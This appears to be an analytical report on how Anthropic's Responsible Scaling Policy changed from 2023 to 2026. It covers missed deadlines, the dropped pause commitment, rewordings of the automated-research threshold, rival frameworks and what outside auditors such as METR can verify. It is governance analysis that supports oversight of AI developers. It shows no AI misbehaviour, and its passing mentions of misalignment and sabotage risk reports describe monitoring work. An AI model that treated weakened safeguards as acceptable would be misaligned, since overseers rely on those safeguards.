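Suppose a company promises to have a working lie detector before it uses any model that can do a week's research alone. The detector is late, and the next model looks close to the threshold. The company can hold the model back and keep its promise, or use the model and openly break it. It can also change "a week's research" to "a month's research" and use the model, in which case the promise doesn't yet apply and nobody records it as missed.

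An auditor therefore has to check, for every policy rewrite, whether a model had met the old condition or was about to, and whether the old safeguard was ready.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and required stricter levels for more capable models. ASL-3, for instance, is meant to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons, and makes it harder to steal a model's weights. If a model was about to become too capable for its safeguards, Anthropic was to pause until it had better ones.

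The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers all the versions, and Anthropic (2026) still listed 3.4 as the latest on 2 December. The last column of the table gives this report's judgement of whether each version made Anthropic's promises easier or harder to keep.

| Version | Effective | Main changes | Easier or harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | Original baseline |
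| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer interval between evaluations; fewer fixed test methods; first threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mostly easier |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Research threshold split in two; new weapons threshold; no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Easier |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause commitment replaced by public goals and industry recommendations; regular Risk Reports | Easier on safeguards, harder on reporting |
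| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Research threshold reworded | Easier on one reading |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Harder |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons revised | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Research threshold reworded again; redactions must be disclosed; fewer staff see the full Risk Reports | Mixed |

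### Three days late

Anthropic's updates page (2026) lists four shortfalls from the policy's first year. In one, Anthropic finished a round of tests for dangerous abilities three days after the three-month limit. It said the delay had let its teams improve the tests. It then raised the limit to six months, saying the shorter one had made teams put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

Anthropic overran the original three-month limit by three days, or about 3%, because good tests took longer than it had forecast. That overrun can't justify extending the limit to six months, so the change depends on the argument about quality. That argument is reasonable, but the new limit also doubles how long a new ability could go unnoticed, unless a large increase in computing power triggers an earlier round of tests.

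Another of the four shortfalls is a clearer forecasting error. The 2023 policy required tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in scale away from a dangerous threshold. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish this safety margin, and it found that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It had promised a measurement it didn't know how to make, and it replaced the fixed margin with a general requirement to estimate how further scaling would affect the results.

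### Two changes shortly before ASL-3

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, because it couldn't rule out that the model had passed the weapons threshold. It had changed its safety policy twice in the previous eight weeks.

On 31 March, Anthropic recorded that it was dropping its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. Under that commitment, it would have had to define its ASL-4 tests by the time the first ASL-3 model arrived, 52 days later. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities don't come in neat groups, and promised instead to review all its thresholds at each upgrade. It may be right about the groups, but an auditor who checks the May release only against the policy then in force will find nothing overdue.

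The other change came eight days before the activation. A footnote had exempted ASL-3 security from having to stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the main weapons danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk.

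This argument would have been just as good in October 2024, when Anthropic last clarified which attackers the standard covered, so the outside situation doesn't explain the timing. The footnote weakened the promise, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic needed the change to meet the standard. If its controls would have stopped those insiders anyway, the footnote made no practical difference. The timing is a reason to suspect that they wouldn't have, and that Anthropic would have missed the standard without the footnote. Only Anthropic's internal security assessments from that May could confirm this.

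### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Anthropic now lists a few measures it will take whatever its competitors do, such as keeping ASL-3 protections. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

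Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it released the new version.

One reason Anthropic gave for changing its policy was that the thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic admits that it misjudged how clear the thresholds would be, which is a forecasting error.

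Another reason for the policy changes was a shift in the political climate outside the companies. Governments had moved slowly on safety and had begun to put competitiveness first.

Anthropic's third reason was that a company acting alone might find the highest safeguards impossible. RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". But Anthropic wrote that it had recognised this difficulty when it designed the policy, and had hoped that governments would be helping by the time it mattered. The failed forecast was therefore about government help, and an auditor should count it as an assumption only if it appears in the 2023 text.

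A collective-action argument underlies all three. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose one company adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe and each of four rivals adds 3. If the company's research and example cut each rival's share by half a point, pausing would raise the total risk by 1 point. If its competition instead makes the rivals hurry and adds half a point to each share, pausing would lower the total by 3 points.

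The argument therefore depends on whether Anthropic does more to make its rivals safer or to speed them up. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its own. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field". No one has reliably measured either effect.

### Assessments of the new policy

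Williams and Freund reviewed the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, though the views are their own. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They became more positive on closer reading because Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and because they preferred that the company state its limits honestly than make a promise it wouldn't keep.

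Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could consider loosening them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still believed the pause was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them. They worry that other companies will now weaken their own promises without adding the new reports, and that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework".

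Critics give more weight to the people who had relied on the promise. thezvi wrote that many had relied on it when making important decisions. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the dropped commitment to pause.

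The critics are right that Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, and a good reason for withdrawing it doesn't help someone who took a job because of it. But the withdrawal doesn't show whether Anthropic would have broken the promise. Anthropic's current policy says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful rivals don't, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before it had to pause, and an auditor should score the promise like any other abandoned goal.

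A company that drops a promise to pause can still pause. Anthropic's policy still commits it to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its main competitors have strong safeguards and it doesn't. On 30 November 2026 it went further than this commitment required. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the company postponed its next frontier model to develop new protections, and that Amodei might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. The delay came amid growing criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

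This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back a model, but weaker evidence that the old promise was unnecessary, because that promise covered training as well as release, and outsiders could tell from it in advance when to expect a pause.

### What counts as automated research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI that can automate AI research more often than any other threshold. Such AI could make every other danger arrive sooner. From March 2025, the policy divided this threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the company then had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. The higher level was a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and it required security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves.

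On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 abolished that level two weeks later, so Anthropic removed the condition when a model was close to meeting it. In Anthropic's favour, it had already promised sabotage risk reports for models clearly beyond Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. These reports partly overlap with the case Anthropic would have had to make under the old condition.

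The remaining threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers asked whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in version 3.1 Anthropic chose progress. The difference is large. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress but computing power still tripled, the gain would be 27-fold (9 × 3). That is one and a half times the normal rate, because 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5. To reach 81-fold with computing power still tripling, algorithms would have to improve at three times their usual pace.

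Anthropic called this a clarification on its updates page but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog. The threshold now takes effect much later than readers would have expected if they took it to be about productivity.

Version 3.4 also clarified that AI tools don't cross the threshold if they only offset a slowdown. If progress would have slowed by half without the tools, and they restore its old pace, AI has doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic doesn't count this because it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress that keeps accelerating. Anthropic added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both rewrites show that the condition was harder to define than Anthropic had expected, and both resolved an ambiguity in a way that delays its obligations.

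On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. A company that only wanted to avoid the threshold would not have announced this. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the announcement in an amended stock-market filing. Anthropic based its decision on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold.

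The condition may have been met earlier. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold on 15 July, 118 days before the announcement. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards "not yet". Anthropic also told investors that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, which suggests that even an honest company can miss the point at which its commitment takes effect.

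Scoring against the two versions gives different results. Under version 2.2, a model at the higher level would have needed security against state-backed thieves before Anthropic could continue, unless the company used its escape clause. Under version 3.4, that level of security is only a recommendation, though Anthropic has to pursue its roadmap goals and report on them. No current model clearly meets the old condition, so the rewrite hasn't yet hidden a missed commitment, but it will if a future model meets the condition before the security is ready.

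The announcement also fits an argument that Williams and Freund report in favour of the rewrite. If crossing a threshold could force a company to stop, the company has a reason not to admit crossing it. Anthropic made the admission nine months after making the consequences milder.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two main rivals had already made their policies depend on what others do. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the February 2025 version, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

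OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's main dangers, choosing to handle it through other policies.

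An auditor should mark both new clauses as "easier", since each allows conduct that the earlier text did not. OpenAI's clause is simpler to audit because it requires an announcement. Neither company had to say how close it was to needing the exemption, so an auditor can't tell from the revisions whether the safeguards were proving harder than expected.

Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024, before either rival added one. The three companies may have reached the same conclusion about competition separately, or the later two may have found it easier to add an escape clause once Anthropic had one. The second explanation would be the kind of imitation that Williams and Freund fear will follow version 3.0.

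### Promises with fixed dates

Companies have also made safety promises with ordinary deadlines. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they signed, so they had already met this commitment. Several others, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the last days before the summit, which suggests that the deadline had an effect. Others missed it. METR's March 2025 list had 12 companies with published policies. The signatories not on it were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, though some of them may regard other documents as their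 framework. Williams and Freund still counted only 12 companies a year later.

The signatories didn't change the deadline, so a changed goal doesn't explain why some of them missed it. For a company that published nothing for a year, low priority is a more plausible explanation than a forecasting error, since a framework takes weeks or months to write and many rivals managed it.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a closer call. It published a draft on the day the summit opened, stated that the draft would apply only to future models not yet in development, and promised an updated version within three months. That made the update due on 10 May 2025. xAI published it on 20 August, 102 days late, and released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in the meantime. The promise had not changed, so the update was simply late. Whether the draft met the Seoul deadline depends on whether a draft counts as a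 framework, which the commitments don't specify.

The signatories also promised in Seoul "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic can't withdraw that promise by editing its own policy, and its changelog doesn't mention Seoul. But under the Seoul text each company sets its own thresholds, so it can comply by changing them. It is clear which companies missed the deadline in the signatories' other promise, but there is no agreed case of a company breaking this one.

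### What an outside auditor would need

The White House deadlines for hiring auditors and setting minimum standards implement an accord it reached with the industry in September 2026. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards, so companies may agree on an auditor's terms before the standards exist. Those terms will determine whether the auditor can make any of the judgements above.

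An auditor who checks only procedure would probably approve every change in Anthropic's table. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review, about once a year, of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company can follow every step for amending a policy and still weaken it just before a safeguard is due. The auditor's contract should cover old versions of the policy as well as the current one, and require the auditor to identify which promises would have come due under each.

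That requires comparing the texts word for word. In May 2026, Anthropic's website had marked-up copies showing the edits in versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not in 3.0, the largest rewrite. The auditor also needs internal records of how ready each safeguard was on the day the company changed the promise. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. They could help because they might see a revision while staff were still arguing about it. He reports that Anthropic has begun working with some.

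Giving an auditor access is of limited use if the auditor can't publish its findings. METR's three reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are examples of what an outside auditor can and can't do.

| METR's review | What it could do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | Concluded that the report didn't adequately support its finding of very low risk | METR relied partly on material the public couldn't see |
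| Misalignment, August report | Published without redactions | Anthropic could have vetoed it, and METR saw only the internal report |
| Automated research, August report | Saw extensive private data and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is the earliest of the three. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that they expected different terms in future. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes redactions made for a serious reason, to avoid helping other developers move faster. An auditor could accept these redactions and still publish a verdict on each promise, such as "the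 safeguard was not ready when the company changed the condition", without revealing how the safeguard works.

Auditors also need to test safeguards themselves, because a company may not know that it has broken a promise. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed before. Comparing versions of the company's policy would not have revealed this gap.

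Anthropic's rules require a full outside review when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met, but it based this on models it expects to build. It could therefore argue that no existing model has crossed the threshold and that the next report doesn't need the review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could request one anyway, but according to thezvi, it had not used that power by August.

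The standards due on 31 January will need the same protection as any other baseline. If each company's auditor saves a dated copy that day and has the right to publish a comparison whenever the company changes the standards, there will at least be a record of the changes.
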